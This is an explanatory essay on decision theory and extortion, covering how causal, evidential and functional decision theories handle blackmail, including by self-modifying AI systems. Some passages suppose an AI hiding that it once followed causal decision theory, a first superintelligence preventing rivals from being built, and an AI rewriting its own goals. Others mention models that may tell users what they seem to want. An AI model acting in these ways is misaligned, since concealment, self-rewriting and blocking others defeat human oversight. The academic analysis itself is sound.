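Gauthier had argued against Lewis that anyone who accepts a policy can't consistently reject the acts it requires. Parfit answers that a policy of deterrence works through the disposition alone, and that the acts are unwelcome side effects. But the disposition and the acts are hard to separate in a transparent agent. If the bomber can read the captive's disposition to refuse, the captive can't also be someone who would hand over the coconut.

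### Resolute choice

The philosopher Edward McClennen offered another answer in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990). He compared several ways of dealing with a plan that one will later want to abandon. A myopic chooser starts the plan without realizing that he won't finish it. A sophisticated chooser foresees this, so he either settles for a plan he expects to complete or uses resources to bind himself. A resolute chooser adopts the best plan and carries it out because he has adopted it.

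A sophisticated Bob knows that he would pay Alice once she threatened him, so he might spend money on a contract that stops him from paying. A resolute Bob decides to refuse and then refuses, so he doesn't need the contract. McClennen argues for resolute choice on the grounds that it saves the cost of binding oneself, much as Gauthier's toxin drinker avoids a night on the couch.

Parfit would say that resolute Bob has a useful disposition but acts irrationally when he refuses. For McClennen, the earlier plan is itself a reason to refuse. This is closer to Gauthier's view, but in its simplest form resolute choice doesn't require Bob to check whether the plan has turned out to be worth adopting. If he considered beforehand that Alice might threaten him anyway, her threat gives him no reason to reconsider. Gauthier once defended a similar view, but came to think that a threatener whose threat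 fails learns that making it was a mistake, and should take that into account.

### An agent that can revise itself

Parfit and Gauthier's disagreement has practical consequences if the captive can still revise herself after hearing the threat. If she can't, they disagree only about whether to call her refusal "rational", since both can advise her to become a threat-ignorer, and once she has, she will refuse.

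On Parfit's view, she should then drop the disposition and hand over the coconut. But the bomber can foresee that she will stop ignoring threats as soon as he makes one, so he can go on threatening her. She therefore has a reason, before he threatens her, to make herself unable to change back, though she could then no longer save herself when the rescue party arrived. A causal decision theorist who can rewrite its own code faces much the same choice.

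Parfit argues that even Gauthier must allow someone disposed to ignore threats to drop that disposition, since it would be in her interests to be someone who loses dispositions whenever they become disastrous. This seems mistaken if the bomber threatening her can predict when she would lose them. Parfit himself assumes that only an unqualified disposition to ignore threats would have served her as well, and a disposition she would drop in an emergency is qualified.

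On Gauthier's view, an agent may have no reason to revise itself. If Bob's policy has deterred ten extorters, he can examine it after Alice's threat and still endorse refusing, so he doesn't need to make it unchangeable. If it has deterred only three, he will give in. A resolute agent would refuse in either case if it had planned for such a threat.

Gauthier's test and resolute choice both concern commitments that agents have made for themselves, but an AI that learned the norm against giving in to extortion from human examples hasn't made one. It could adopt the norm as its own policy if it thought about extortion before anyone threatened it, but if it first examined the norm after receiving a threat, it would have no earlier plan to honour.

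Gauthier doesn't fully explain why past benefits should count in favour of a refusal that will now be disastrous. He also leaves open how broadly to define a policy. Bob might have gained overall from refusing to pay if he counts every demand he has ever deterred, but lost overall if he counts only threats to destroy all his money. Whether he should pay Alice would then depend on which threats he counts. Gauthier concedes that no account of reasons can guarantee that an agent does best as judged from every point in time.

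Parfit's advice to change one's disposition in advance depends on who acts first. He notes that the bomber foolishly failed to threaten that he would ignore any such change. If the bomber had done so, the captive might have gained nothing by becoming someone who ignores threats. Parfit also argues that in a world without deception, each person would probably gain, whatever others did, by becoming someone who carries out their own threats and ignores other people's. If everyone did this, nobody could profit from threats, but a single careless threat could still end in disaster, and everyone might be worse off than if nobody had changed.

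## A causal reasoner blackmailed on the basis of its old code

Parfit's captive protects herself by becoming someone who ignores threats, which works because the bomber can see that she has changed. It is less clear what she should do if he instead uses an exact record of what she was like last year to decide whether to threaten her. People don't leave records that good, but anyone who copies an AI's code can keep studying the copy after the AI has rewritten itself.

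Soares and Fallenstein (2014) use three blackmail problems in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* to ask whether programmers could build an AI with a flawed way of making decisions and leave it to fix the flaw itself. They conclude that an AI following causal decision theory (CDT) would fix only part of the flaw.

### Counterfactual Blackmail

A wealthy AI trades on the stock market. A researcher known to be honest gets hold of its source code, which lets him predict its behaviour perfectly. He has written a virus that would crash the market and cost him and the AI at least $150 million each. Once released, the virus lies dormant for a day, and the AI can stop it only by sending him $100 million. He is very cautious, so he releases it only if he is quite sure that the AI will pay.

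This is extortion, because the researcher has no reason to release the virus except the payment. By the same calculation as for Alice, a less cautious extorter would go ahead whenever the chance of payment was above 60%.

Like Bob, an AI that follows CDT pays once it has been threatened, because $100 million is less than $150 million. The researcher foresees this and releases the virus. He would not have released it against an AI that refuses to pay, and that AI would have lost nothing.

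The same AI would have chosen differently if it had known that the blackmailer was about to steal its code. What it did to its code then would affect his prediction, so CDT would tell it to become a refuser. If it were certain that he would otherwise blackmail it, it should be willing to pay almost $100 million to become one.

### Retro Blackmail

In Retro Blackmail, the researcher already has the AI's original code. The AI knows this, and it can still rewrite itself before he decides whether to release the virus. For example, it could install a patch that makes it refuse all such demands. The researcher knows the AI has this opportunity, so he has to predict whether it will install the patch.

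If the AI is the kind of system that would install the patch, the blackmailer can work that out from its original code, and he won't release the virus. Causal decision theory still tells the AI to decline the patch. Nothing the AI does now can change the code he is studying, so it treats that copy as a separate agent whose choice is fixed.

| | The copy would install the patch | The copy would decline the patch |
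|---|---|---|
| **The AI installs it** | No threat, loses nothing | Refuses the threat, loses $150 million |
| **The AI declines it** | No threat, loses nothing | Pays, loses $100 million |

Declining is never worse, and it is $50 million better if the copy would decline. But the AI and the copy run the same code and face the same choice, so either both install the patch or both decline it. The only possible outcomes are therefore losing nothing and losing $100 million. CDT doesn't account for this because the link between the AI and the copy is logical, not causal.

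If the AI thinks the copy would decline the patch with probability *q*, it expects to lose 150*q* million dollars with the patch and 100*q* million without it. It would therefore pay up to 50*q* million dollars to avoid the patch. Soares and Fallenstein note that *q* can consistently be 1, depending on how one draws the causal graph, and that the AI would then pay $49 million to avoid the patch. It would then pay the researcher $100 million, losing $149 million in total. If the AI were certain that the copy would install the patch, it would be indifferent and might install it too, but the slightest doubt would make it decline.

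Nobody is likely to predict a superintelligence perfectly, but Soares and Fallenstein point out that problems like this don't require it. With these payoffs, a risk-neutral extorter needs only 60% confidence in his prediction. Still, he has to work out from old code how a system will rewrite itself, possibly after it has become much more capable than he is. The problem therefore seems more serious when the extorter is another superintelligence than when he is a human with a stolen copy of the code.

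### What CDT would change itself into

Suppose someone is about to copy a CDT agent and have the two copies play a prisoner's dilemma. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. CDT recommends that the agent rewrite itself to cooperate before the copying, because this will cause both copies to cooperate and earn 2 each. If it doesn't, each copy can still rewrite itself afterwards. CDT then recommends against it, even though the agent's goals haven't changed, because one copy's rewriting no longer affects the other.

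Soares and Fallenstein conclude from this that a CDT agent modifying itself at a time *t* would adopt a procedure that always does whatever would have been best according to causal reasoning carried out at *t*. The modified agent does well against predictors who examine it after *t*, but as badly as before against those who rely on something that existed before *t*.

Arbital's *Son of CDT* describes this successor using Newcomb's problem. A predictor puts $1 million in a closed box if it expects you to take only that box, and leaves the box empty if it expects you to also take a second box containing $1,000. Under CDT, you take both, because your choice can't change what is already in the closed box. The philosopher Schwarz considers it uncontroversial that you should bind yourself to taking one box if you can do so before the prediction is made. Son of CDT takes one box if the predictor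 examined Son of CDT itself, but takes both if the predictor examined the original CDT agent and deduced what it would build. Any agents that Son of CDT builds also take both boxes when the prediction was based on the original agent.

Whether a threat counts as old depends on what caused it. If the sender relies on a copy of the reasoner's code made before the change, the threat counts as old even if it arrives in ten years' time.

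A CDT agent would not build a fully updateless successor, even though such a successor would lose nothing in Retro Blackmail. The agent judges a successor by what building it would cause, and building one today can't change what the researcher has already read. *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), which argues that agents should choose as if fixing the output of their decision procedure wherever it is run or predicted, counts this against CDT. It gives a theory that tells agents to change how they decide as soon as possible credit for recognising its own flaws, but does not consider it a strong candidate for the correct theory of rational choice. Parfit thought it could be rational to make oneself irrational, so he would not have accepted this objection.

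A CDT agent may have another way out. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, start from the idea that someone facing Newcomb's problem should perhaps suspect they are in a simulation run by the predictor. If they are, taking only one box causes the predictor to fill it, so CDT might recommend doing that.

The same idea could protect the AI in Retro Blackmail. Suppose it assigns probability *r* to being the version the researcher is running. If it is that version, installing the patch stops him from releasing the virus and saves the real AI at least $100 million. If it is the real AI, installing the patch costs at most $50 million. So it should install the patch if 100*r* > 50(1 − *r*), that is, if *r* is above one third. An AI that thought it equally likely to be either version would install it.

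This works only if the simulated AI cares what happens to the real one's money, and if the researcher makes his prediction by running a copy detailed enough that it can't tell it is a copy. If he reasons about the code in outline instead of running a copy, there may be no simulated AI that the AI could turn out to be.

### Evidential Blackmail

Evidential decision theory (EDT) fails in a different case. The trading AI has invested in a company whose chief executive may be involved in a scandal. It puts the chance of a scandal at 0.4% and would lose $150 million if there were one. The researcher finds out whether there is a scandal and predicts whether the AI would pay him $100 million if he sent it a certain message. He sends the message if there is no scandal and the AI would pay, or if there is a scandal and the AI would refuse. In the message, he explains all this and asks for the money.

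An AI that follows EDT pays because, given the message, paying means there is no scandal and it loses $100 million, while refusing means there is a scandal and it loses $150 million. But paying does nothing to prevent a scandal. An AI that pays receives the message whenever there isn't one, which is 99.6% of the time, so it expects to lose about $100.2 million overall, compared with $0.6 million for an AI that refuses. A CDT agent refuses because its payment has no effect on whether there is a scandal.

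Some philosophers have argued that EDT avoids such mistakes when an agent knows itself well enough. Soares and Fallenstein designed this problem as a case where that defence fails.

Soares and Fallenstein say only that EDT is unstable under self-modification in much the same way as CDT, but the two seem to differ in which changes they recommend. Before any message arrives, an EDT agent would turn itself into a refuser, because learning that it had become one would be very good news. It should also install the patch in Retro Blackmail, provided it doesn't already know what the copy will do, because installing it is evidence that the copy does the same. EDT is limited by what the agent has already learned. *Functional Decision Theory* calls it alarming that EDT agents can expect to suffer from learning more about their surroundings or their own dispositions. An AI that started with EDT and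 one that started with CDT could therefore both revise themselves carefully and end up with different decision procedures.

Despite its name, Evidential Blackmail isn't extortion, because the researcher doesn't threaten to do anything. An AI could have a strong norm against giving in to extortion and still pay him.

### An AI that starts out refusing

Soares and Fallenstein don't consider an AI that already has a refusal norm, so we can only infer what would happen to it. Suppose such an AI learned the norm from people, otherwise follows CDT, and reviews the norm before anyone threatens it.

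The AI has good reason to keep the norm when dealing with anyone who will examine it after the review, because doing so will cause them to expect a refusal and leave it alone. For people who modelled it before the review, CDT recommends an exception. If one of them makes a threat with the same sums at stake as the researcher's, giving in saves the AI $50 million and, according to CDT, can't make such threats more likely.

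A researcher with the original code can foresee the exception, so the norm he finds there doesn't deter him. He wouldn't have blackmailed an AI that had the same norm but couldn't revise it, so the ability to reflect has cost this AI $100 million.

The norm may also be what CDT recommended at an earlier stage. Developers who reason causally and build an AI before anyone else has seen its code should want it to refuse extortion. If they then give it CDT and let it edit itself, the same kind of causal reasoning will lead it to undo part of their work.

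Several things could stop this. For example, the extorter might see that the early version refuses to give in and fail to foresee that it will change its mind. The norm would then protect the AI even though the AI would have made an exception for him.

Paying might also attract other extorters. Refusing costs the AI $50 million more than paying, so under CDT it should refuse if a payment would lead to more than $50 million in further losses. Such losses are quite possible if others can see only that the AI paid. If they can read its new code, they will see that the exception doesn't apply to them.

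Extorters would also have an incentive to falsely claim that they had relied on an old copy. The AI's rule for handling such claims affects whether people make them, so under CDT it should demand strong proof. The exception could be quite narrow, but it would still cover anyone who really had the old code.

It also matters when the AI reviews its norm. If it first does so after the virus is out, it is in the same position as the CDT agent in Counterfactual Blackmail, and it will pay unless it expects its refusal to deter others later. An AI that values refusal in itself would still refuse if it valued refusing more than $50 million.

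Some AI safety researchers have argued that a similar weakness appears in the ultimatum game. Suppose an updateless responder works out from the AI's original code that the AI will offer whatever a stubborn enough responder demands. The responder then adopts a policy of rejecting anything below $9.99 out of $10. The AI can't cause the responder to have reasoned differently, so it offers $9.99 and keeps one cent, and it builds successors that would do the same. An inherited sense of fairness might have stopped it from proposing this split, but CDT would recommend an exception here too.

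### Threats with no causal connection

In Retro Blackmail, the AI's payment switches off the virus. If Alice makes a purely acausal threat, by contrast, nothing Bob does can affect her region, so changing his own region to suit her would only leave him worse off. If he follows CDT, he won't do it, whether or not he has a norm against giving in. If Alice's model of him is accurate, she will predict this and have no reason to threaten him.

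Revising himself wouldn't make Bob more vulnerable to the blackmailer. Her model of him doesn't causally depend on any change he makes, so his revised self, Son of CDT, would ignore her too. The norm against giving in to extortion makes no difference in this case, and he could drop it without inviting acausal threats.

That conclusion is less secure if Bob thinks he may be part of Alice's model. He might then expect his answer to affect what she does, even by CDT's standards. He should refuse if she would give up after seeing the model refuse, but he may have a reason to give in if she would respond by carrying out the threat. Suspecting that it is inside a model could therefore make a CDT agent vulnerable to Alice, even though the same suspicion could help it resist the researcher.

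### Whether a decision theory can correct itself

DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* sets out research plans for the Center on Long-Term Risk, which works to prevent catastrophic conflict between AI systems. Citing Cooper and others, he states that AIs' attitudes to decision theory "aren't self-correcting". He asks how much later AIs' bargaining incentives might therefore depend on the attitudes of earlier AIs and the people who built them, even if nobody deliberately locks those attitudes in.

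Experience may not teach a CDT agent to act differently in Retro Blackmail. A system that wrongly predicts a dry day finds out when it rains, but a CDT agent that loses $100 million to the researcher finds out only that he released the virus, which it believes it couldn't have prevented. By its own standard it made the best choice available, so it has no mistake to learn from. Jesse Clifton and a co-author argue more generally that requiring decision procedures to "perform well" gives little guidance about which one to use. Everyone can agree that it is bad to choose a course of action that is certain to be worse than another, but people still disagree about whether the AI in Retro Blackmail could have had the better outcome, and they need a decision theory to settle that.

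AI safety researchers have debated online whether this is a problem for a self-improving AI. One argument is that people noticed CDT makes agents exploitable and looked for something better, so a system at least as intelligent should be able to do the same. One reply is that greater intelligence makes an AI better at finding what its current procedure recommends, and CDT recommends Son of CDT. On this view, a decision theory is more like a goal than a factual belief. Others expect at least some convergence, as happens among people who start with different beliefs and see the same evidence.

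A system could also treat the choice of a decision theory as a philosophical question, instead of settling it with its current theory. The reply that intelligence only entrenches CDT depends on the assumption that the AI's decision procedure governs everything it does, including how it responds to arguments. An AI trained on human writing may have no such fixed procedure, and an argument might persuade it as it would a person. It could still reason badly about the question, and one worry in the debate is that it would avoid CDT but make a subtler mistake that weakened its bargaining position.

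Others think the flaw might never matter. If a CDT agent were the first superintelligence, it might prevent anyone from building a rival that could exploit it. It might also hide that it had once followed CDT. But hiding this would not work against someone who already had the old code, and preventing rivals on Earth would not stop those beyond the agent's reach.

*Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner’s dilemmas* (2026) provides some evidence about present systems. The experimenters told the language model Kimi K2.6 that it was playing a prisoner's dilemma against another instance of itself. They collected its answers in groups, scored each answer by its average result against the others in its group, and reinforced those that scored above the group's average. Defecting always scores at least as well as the average on this measure, so training pushed the model towards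 defection, although both instances would have earned more by cooperating.

The training also changed what the model said about decision theory in general. It was 3.4 times as likely as before to choose CDT when the experimenters asked which theory was correct. On 130 questions, 24 answers changed from agreeing only with EDT to agreeing only with CDT, and two changed the other way. The set-up was deliberately simple, and a model's stated opinion may not match how it would act under threat. But the model became more favourable to CDT because of how the experimenters scored its answers, without anyone giving it a new argument.

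A 2021 proof by Bell, Linsefors and colleagues gives a theoretical reason to expect pressure in this direction. They showed that a common type of reinforcement learner, which learns the value of each action, can settle only on a policy whose actions are best given that the agent has that policy. Taking one box in Newcomb's problem fails this test, because if the predictor already expects you to take one box, taking both earns an extra $1,000.

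More capable models don't seem to have moved towards CDT so far. In the same report, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each chose functional decision theory 100 times out of 100. Their training may have produced this choice, or, as one commenter suggested, they may have given the answer the user seemed to want.

The discussion of *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* also covers whether commercial pressure would correct a bias towards CDT. Companies want copies of their AIs to work together, so they have reason to train the copies not to defect against each other. One commenter replied that Son of CDT would satisfy all of these incentives, so companies would have no reason to make their AIs think sensibly about decision theory beyond that point. Another thought that training for cooperation was more likely to push models towards EDT or functional decision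 theory, because models already know these as reasons to cooperate with a copy.

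## Refusing blackmail as a policy

A causal reasoner refuses blackmail reliably only if it has bound itself to refuse before the blackmailer examines it. An agent that follows functional decision theory (FDT) doesn't need to bind itself. It can refuse even if it first thinks about blackmail after receiving the threat, and even if it places no value on defiance.

*Functional Decision Theory*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, illustrates this with a case called Mechanical Blackmail. A blackmailer has information that incriminates both her and her target. She has written a program that would publish it online, costing each of them $1 million. Once she starts the program, it notifies the target, and only the target can stop it, by wiring the blackmailer $1,000 within 24 hours. The blackmailer wants the money but doesn't want to incriminate herself, so she starts the program only if she predicts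 that the target will pay, and her predictions are always correct.

Bob could doubt that Alice would press the button after he refused, but here the program does the harm without any further decision by the blackmailer. Agents that follow CDT or EDT pay, because losing $1,000 is better than losing $1 million. The blackmailer foresees that they will pay and therefore starts the program.

### How FDT arrives at refusal

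FDT treats a decision as the output of a mathematical function. Anyone who predicts an agent accurately has to arrive at the same output as the agent, just as two working calculators give the same answer to 6288 + 1048 even though neither affects the other. Yudkowsky and Soares call this kind of link subjunctive dependence.

Their FDT agent, Fiona, receives the letter and reasons as follows:

1. Her response to such a letter and the blackmailer's prediction of that response both depend on the same function.
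2. If the function's output is "pay", the blackmailer predicted this and started the program, so Fiona loses $1,000.
3. If the output is "refuse", the blackmailer predicted that instead and never started the program, so Fiona loses nothing.
4. Losing nothing is better, so she refuses.

The third step describes a world without a letter, although Fiona is holding one. She uses the letter to identify her decision, which is how to respond to letters like this, but she doesn't hold its existence fixed when she compares her options. A CDT agent does hold it fixed, so it sees a choice between losing $1,000 and losing $1 million. Because this blackmailer never makes mistakes, Fiona never actually gets a letter.

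This is very close to updateless reasoning, and the version of FDT that Yudkowsky and Soares prefer chooses a whole policy, as UDT does. Soares and Fallenstein explain why this appeals to someone building an agent that might face blackmail. The builder wants the agent to have the best overall policy, even if that policy includes an act that looks bad once the threat has arrived.

### How accurate the blackmailer has to be

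Fiona also refuses some blackmailers who make mistakes. Suppose that the blackmailer wrongly expects a refuser to pay 0.09% of the time. A payer always loses $1,000, while a refuser loses $1 million in 0.09% of cases, or $900 on average. Fiona therefore refuses, even though the letter shows that she is one of the unlucky refusers. At an error rate of 0.11%, refusing would cost $1,100 on average and she would pay. (*Functional Decision Theory* gives this second rate as 0.011%, apparently a slip, since refusing would then cost only $110.)

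The blackmailer might also make the opposite mistake and pass over someone who would have paid. Let *q* be the probability that she predicts correctly, whichever kind of agent she faces. A payer then loses 1,000*q* dollars on average and a refuser loses 1,000,000(1 − *q*). Refusing is the better policy when

1,000,000(1 − *q*) < 1,000*q*,

which means that *q* must be above 1,000/1,001, or about 99.9%. Yudkowsky and Soares don't give this formula, but it follows from their payoffs and works for other threats too. If the demand is *D* and the harm is *H*, *q* must be above *H*/(*H* + *D*).

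| Threat | Demand | Harm to the target | Refusing is better if *q* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| The researcher's market virus | $100 million | $150 million | 60% |
| Alice's button | $1,000 | $10,000 | 91% |
| Mechanical Blackmail | $1,000 | $1 million | 99.9% |

Accuracy matters here only because it leads the blackmailer to threaten payers more often than refusers. Refusal is worthwhile in Mechanical Blackmail only if the blackmailer is more than 1,000 times as likely to threaten a payer as a refuser. The threshold is ten times for Alice and one and a half times for the researcher. An extorter facing updateless targets therefore has an incentive to threaten great harm while demanding little.

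A policy of refusing blackmail can fail to protect anyone, even if the blackmailer is cautious. She would lose $1 million if the target refused, so she should start the program only if she is more than 99.9% sure that the target will pay. But if 9,999 people in 10,000 would pay, she can be that sure about a stranger, and she would threaten refusers as often as payers.

### What "fair" means

An agent that can rewrite itself might want to switch to CDT when the letter arrives, long enough to pay. Fiona wouldn't, because the blackmailer would predict that an algorithm that makes this switch will pay. She doesn't need to rewrite herself to refuse in Retro Blackmail either, since anyone who studies her old code will find that she already refuses. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that FDT is, "so far as we know, reflectively stable in fair problems".

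They call a problem fair if the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on how it behaves in that problem. Mechanical Blackmail is fair because the blackmailer cares only whether the target would pay. A problem in which a mind reader gives $1 million to everyone who follows EDT is unfair, because the reward depends on how agents decide rather than on what they do. The claim needs a restriction like this because someone could always punish agents for using a particular decision theory, which would give them a reason to abandon it.

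Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that they can't yet define fairness precisely. Suppose someone copies Fiona and punishes anyone who acts as the copy does. The punishment depends only on behaviour, but Fiona can't escape it, while an agent with a different decision theory might. This seems unfair to Fiona, and Yudkowsky and Soares don't know a principled way to correct for it.

The claim of stability is therefore unproven. Yudkowsky and Soares tried to construct an intuitively fair problem in which FDT loses to a rival, and couldn't. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020) later presented FDT in a peer-reviewed philosophy journal as a solution to counterexamples to both CDT and EDT. Solving counterexamples makes a theory more credible, but it doesn't prove that agents would always want to keep it.

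In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz suggests a case in which FDT agents do worse than CDT agents. He imagines deciding whether to have children, which he knows would make him miserable. He has reason to think that his father followed FDT and faced the same choice. If the right choice under FDT were not to have children, he would probably never have been born, and he would rather be miserable than not exist. Under FDT he should therefore have children, while a CDT agent can decline and live happily. One commenter replied that the comparison is unfair, because declining means a good life for the CDT agent and probably no life at all for the FDT agent. Without an agreed definition of fairness, it is hard to say who is right.

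FDT also requires agents to reason from mathematical falsehoods. To consider paying, Fiona has to suppose that a function outputs "pay" when it in fact outputs "refuse". Schwarz points out that anything follows from a mathematical falsehood, including both that the blackmailer sent the letter and that she didn't. FDT therefore needs a rule for deciding which consequences to consider, and Yudkowsky and Soares list finding one among their main open problems.

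*A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), by the philosopher William MacAskill, describes someone who predicts people's choices from their nationality, because Scots tend to choose one way and the English another. This involves nothing like running a person's algorithm, so FDT would apparently treat the prediction as a mere correlation and give the same advice as causal decision theory. A blackmailer might similarly target an AI because other systems from the same developer have usually paid. If those systems paid because they reason as this one does, her prediction may depend on the AI's decision, and the AI may have reason to refuse. If she is relying only on the developer's reputation, the AI should probably pay. FDT doesn't yet give a precise way to tell these cases apart.

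### Refusing when the threat has already arrived

Schwarz also objects to the refusal itself. Suppose a secret would ruin you if it came out, and you can keep it quiet by paying a blackmailer $1. She is extremely reliable at predicting people but not infallible, and you are certain you'll never be in such a situation again. Schwarz thinks it would be insane not to pay. He considers it irrelevant that people who refuse to pay rarely receive such threats, because you have already received one.

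A commenter answered that FDT does pay a fallible blackmailer if the demand is small enough. Schwarz replied that FDT would still refuse if the blackmailer were reliable enough. Both are right. If ruin costs you $100,000, then by the formula above you should pay $1 unless the blackmailer's accuracy exceeds 99.999%.

MacAskill gives a harsher example, in which you must take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a bomb that will burn you to death if you take that box. The right box is empty but costs $100 to take. A predictor, now long dead, simulated you and put the bomb in the left box only if she expected you to take the right one. She errs once in a trillion trillion cases. She left a note saying that she expected you to take the right box, and you are the last person in the universe, so your choice can't influence anyone else. According to MacAskill, FDT tells you to take the left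 box and burn. He thinks any plausible theory must tell agents who are certain of each option's outcome to choose the option with the best one.

In a comment on the critique, Abram Demski defended taking the left box by considering how people come to face this choice. Before the prediction, a policy of taking the left box has a one in a trillion trillion chance of leading to burning to death, while a policy of taking the right box almost certainly costs $100. The left-box policy is better unless burning to death is worse than losing 10²⁶ dollars. Demski thinks we should evaluate policies by these original probabilities because the problem's description implies that things could have gone otherwise.

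MacAskill replied that this standard ignores evidence. If you once expected to prefer avocado sandwiches but have since found that you like hummus better, you should choose hummus. Demski answered that the best policy from the start was to eat whichever sandwich you turned out to like. Updateless agents can therefore respond to what they learn. For example, Bob's policy can be to refuse extorters who predict him well and pay those who don't.

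Another online reply to Schwarz was that someone holding a blackmail letter may exist only in the blackmailer's reasoning, and that their refusal there prevents the real letter from being sent. Schwarz answered that he is sure he's real and that nothing he does could make him hypothetical. As the discussion of simulations in Retro Blackmail suggested, an AI has less reason to be sure it's real, because a blackmailer with its code could run it in a simulation.

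Schwarz accepts that neither side can prove its case from neutral premises. Among agents who have already received a threat, those who pay do better, but refusers may do better over their whole lives because they receive fewer threats. MacAskill would use CDT to judge dispositions and acts separately, so becoming someone who refuses can be right even though refusing is wrong. This is essentially Parfit's view of the captive, and it has the same consequence for an agent that can edit itself.

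Schwarz would instead make agents refuse by changing what they value. If a CDT agent is so proud that it would rather ruin both sides than submit, refusing is its best act, and extorters who know this leave it alone. An inherited norm that an AI values for its own sake would work the same way. One commenter complained that this approach abandons the distinction between goals and strategies. The approach also makes the agent less flexible, since it might refuse even when refusing deters nobody.

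### Refusal as a kept commitment

Some AI safety researchers think the two sides are answering different questions. They propose that CDT and EDT are about which act is rational now, while FDT and UDT are about what an agent should have committed itself to. CDT already favours binding yourself before a blackmailer predicts how you will respond. You could go further and commit yourself today to doing whatever it would have been good to commit to. This would cover threats you haven't thought of and lead you to act much as FDT recommends. You would refuse out of something like loyalty to your earlier self, without having to believe that refusing changes the past or even that it is rational.

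This is similar to McClennen's resolute choice, and it makes the refusal easier to understand. But for a system that can rewrite itself, it matters which account is true of it. Unlike Fiona, an agent that thinks paying is rational and refuses only because of an earlier commitment would gain by deleting that commitment once the letter arrives. It will keep refusing only if it can't delete the commitment or cares about being loyal. If it followed CDT when it made the commitment, the commitment wouldn't cover threats based on older copies of its code, as in Retro Blackmail.

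### When most other targets pay

Stuart Armstrong argues in *Blackmail, continued* that even a perfect updateless agent must sometimes give in to blackmail. His example is plea bargaining in the United States. Prosecutors threaten defendants with so many charges that most of them plead guilty to a lesser one. For this to work, prosecutors must occasionally try a defendant who refuses and obtain an enormous sentence. A defendant who announces that he never accepts such offers may lead prosecutors to choose him for that trial.

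Armstrong argues that, in practice, defendants are not all updateless and people are not perfectly rational mind readers. If all defendants were updateless, they would all refuse to plead guilty, and prosecutors would have no reason to threaten them. If everyone were perfectly rational and could read minds, prosecutors would see that punishing an updateless defendant doesn't make the others more likely to plead guilty.

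Whether refusal deters Alice depends on how many people refuse. Suppose she can't tell payers from refusers, so she threatens all 100 people in a town and presses a button whenever someone refuses. If everyone pays, she makes $100,000. If only Bob refuses, she still makes $98,500, so his refusal gives her no reason to stop and costs him $9,000 more than paying would. If 70 people refuse, she loses $5,000 and would have done better to threaten no one.

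Bob can't produce 70 refusals by himself, but 70 copies of one AI might, because they would all reach the same decision. Under FDT, each copy should take this into account. Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar point about ten agents who can each spend $1,000 to vote, where an agent gets $1 million only if all ten vote. Causal reasoners vote only if they already expect the others to, while FDT agents vote. A widely copied AI could therefore have good reason to refuse in situations where a lone human should pay.

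Refusers could also try to make themselves recognisable. Commenters on Armstrong's essay pointed out that for this to work, a prosecutor must be able to identify refusers and also convince ordinary defendants that he can. Otherwise, those defendants will see refusers get off lightly and start refusing too. One commenter compared the typical prosecutor to a simple computer script that threatens everyone with many charges and punishes those who don't plead guilty, whatever they signal. Another replied that prosecutors follow this script because it works and would presumably stop if it didn't, but a handful of refusers wouldn't make it fail.

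### Where the norm and the policy disagree

Suppose an AI has inherited a simple norm of never giving in to extortion and compares it with the policy it would choose by updateless reasoning. Under either policy, the AI would refuse blackmailers who accurately predict who will give in and threaten only those people, but the policies differ in some other cases.

| Case | Inherited norm | Updateless policy |
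|---|---|---|
| Accurate predictor who threatens only likely payers | Refuse | Refuse |
| Threatener who ignores incentives | Refuse | Usually pay if the harm is worse |
| Poor predictor | Refuse | Depends on the demand and the harm |
| Natural hazard | Doesn't apply | Pay for protection if it is worth the cost |
| Insulting demand with no real harm behind it | Refuse | Refuse unless complying is worthwhile anyway |

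Suppose an extorter has died but his program keeps threatening everyone on a list. Refusing can't deter him, so the updateless policy is to pay if that is cheaper than refusing and won't encourage other extorters. The norm still forbids paying, because the program is making a threat to get money. However, Samin's condition for inflexible proposers applies here too, so the AI shouldn't pay if the extorter wrote the program because he expected people to give in.

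If an extorter predicts poorly, say with 80% accuracy, the best policy depends on the stakes. In the case of the researcher's virus, refusers lose $30 million on average and payers lose $80 million, so the AI should refuse. In the case of Alice's button, refusers lose $2,000 on average and payers lose $800, so it should pay. The human norm may be less rigid than the table suggests, since many people would probably agree with Schwarz that you should pay $1 to avoid ruin. An AI trained on human judgments might learn that exception along with the norm.

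Natural hazards seem easy because a flood doesn't predict anyone's behaviour, but MacAskill points out that we can imagine a series of cases in which a simple physical process gradually becomes more like a predictor. FDT's recommendation must change suddenly at some point in the series, and he finds it implausible that a tiny physical difference could matter so much. This seems less troubling for extortion if the link between the AI's policy and the threat can vary in strength. The expected losses from paying and from refusing then change gradually and are equal at the point where the recommendation switches, so a wrong choice there makes little difference.

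Updateless reasoning also covers some cases that the norm against giving in to extortion doesn't. For example, Evidential Blackmail involves no threat, but under both functional and causal decision theory, the AI still shouldn't pay.

Anger at being threatened can make the norm against giving in too broad. One commenter on Armstrong's essay, a doctor in Finland, described relatives who threaten complaints and bad press unless an elderly patient jumps the queue for a nursing home. The doctor had never given in, and had faced nothing worse than some badmouthing. But the doctor had sometimes done what relatives demanded because it was the right medical decision anyway, and worried that this looked like giving in. An AI that inherited people's anger at threats might refuse even when the demand was medically right, which would harm the patient. An AI following the updateless policy would do what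 was medically right unless appearing to give in would attract enough further threats to outweigh the benefit.

Updateless reflection therefore supports only part of the inherited norm. It gives the AI a reason to refuse when expecting a refusal would deter enough of the people who might threaten it, but not a reason to refuse every threat or to punish people for being insulting. The AI might still keep a broader rule than these calculations suggest, because every exception requires it to judge how a threatener makes decisions, and extorters would gain by pretending to be poor predictors or to have no control over their own threats. A superintelligence that could reliably detect such pretense could safely allow itself more exceptions than a person could.

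## An AI that makes refusal part of its goals

Schwarz's proud agent refuses blackmail because it would rather be ruined than submit, so it doesn't need an unusual decision theory. An AI without that pride might decide to acquire it. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) tells a story about an AI that does this.

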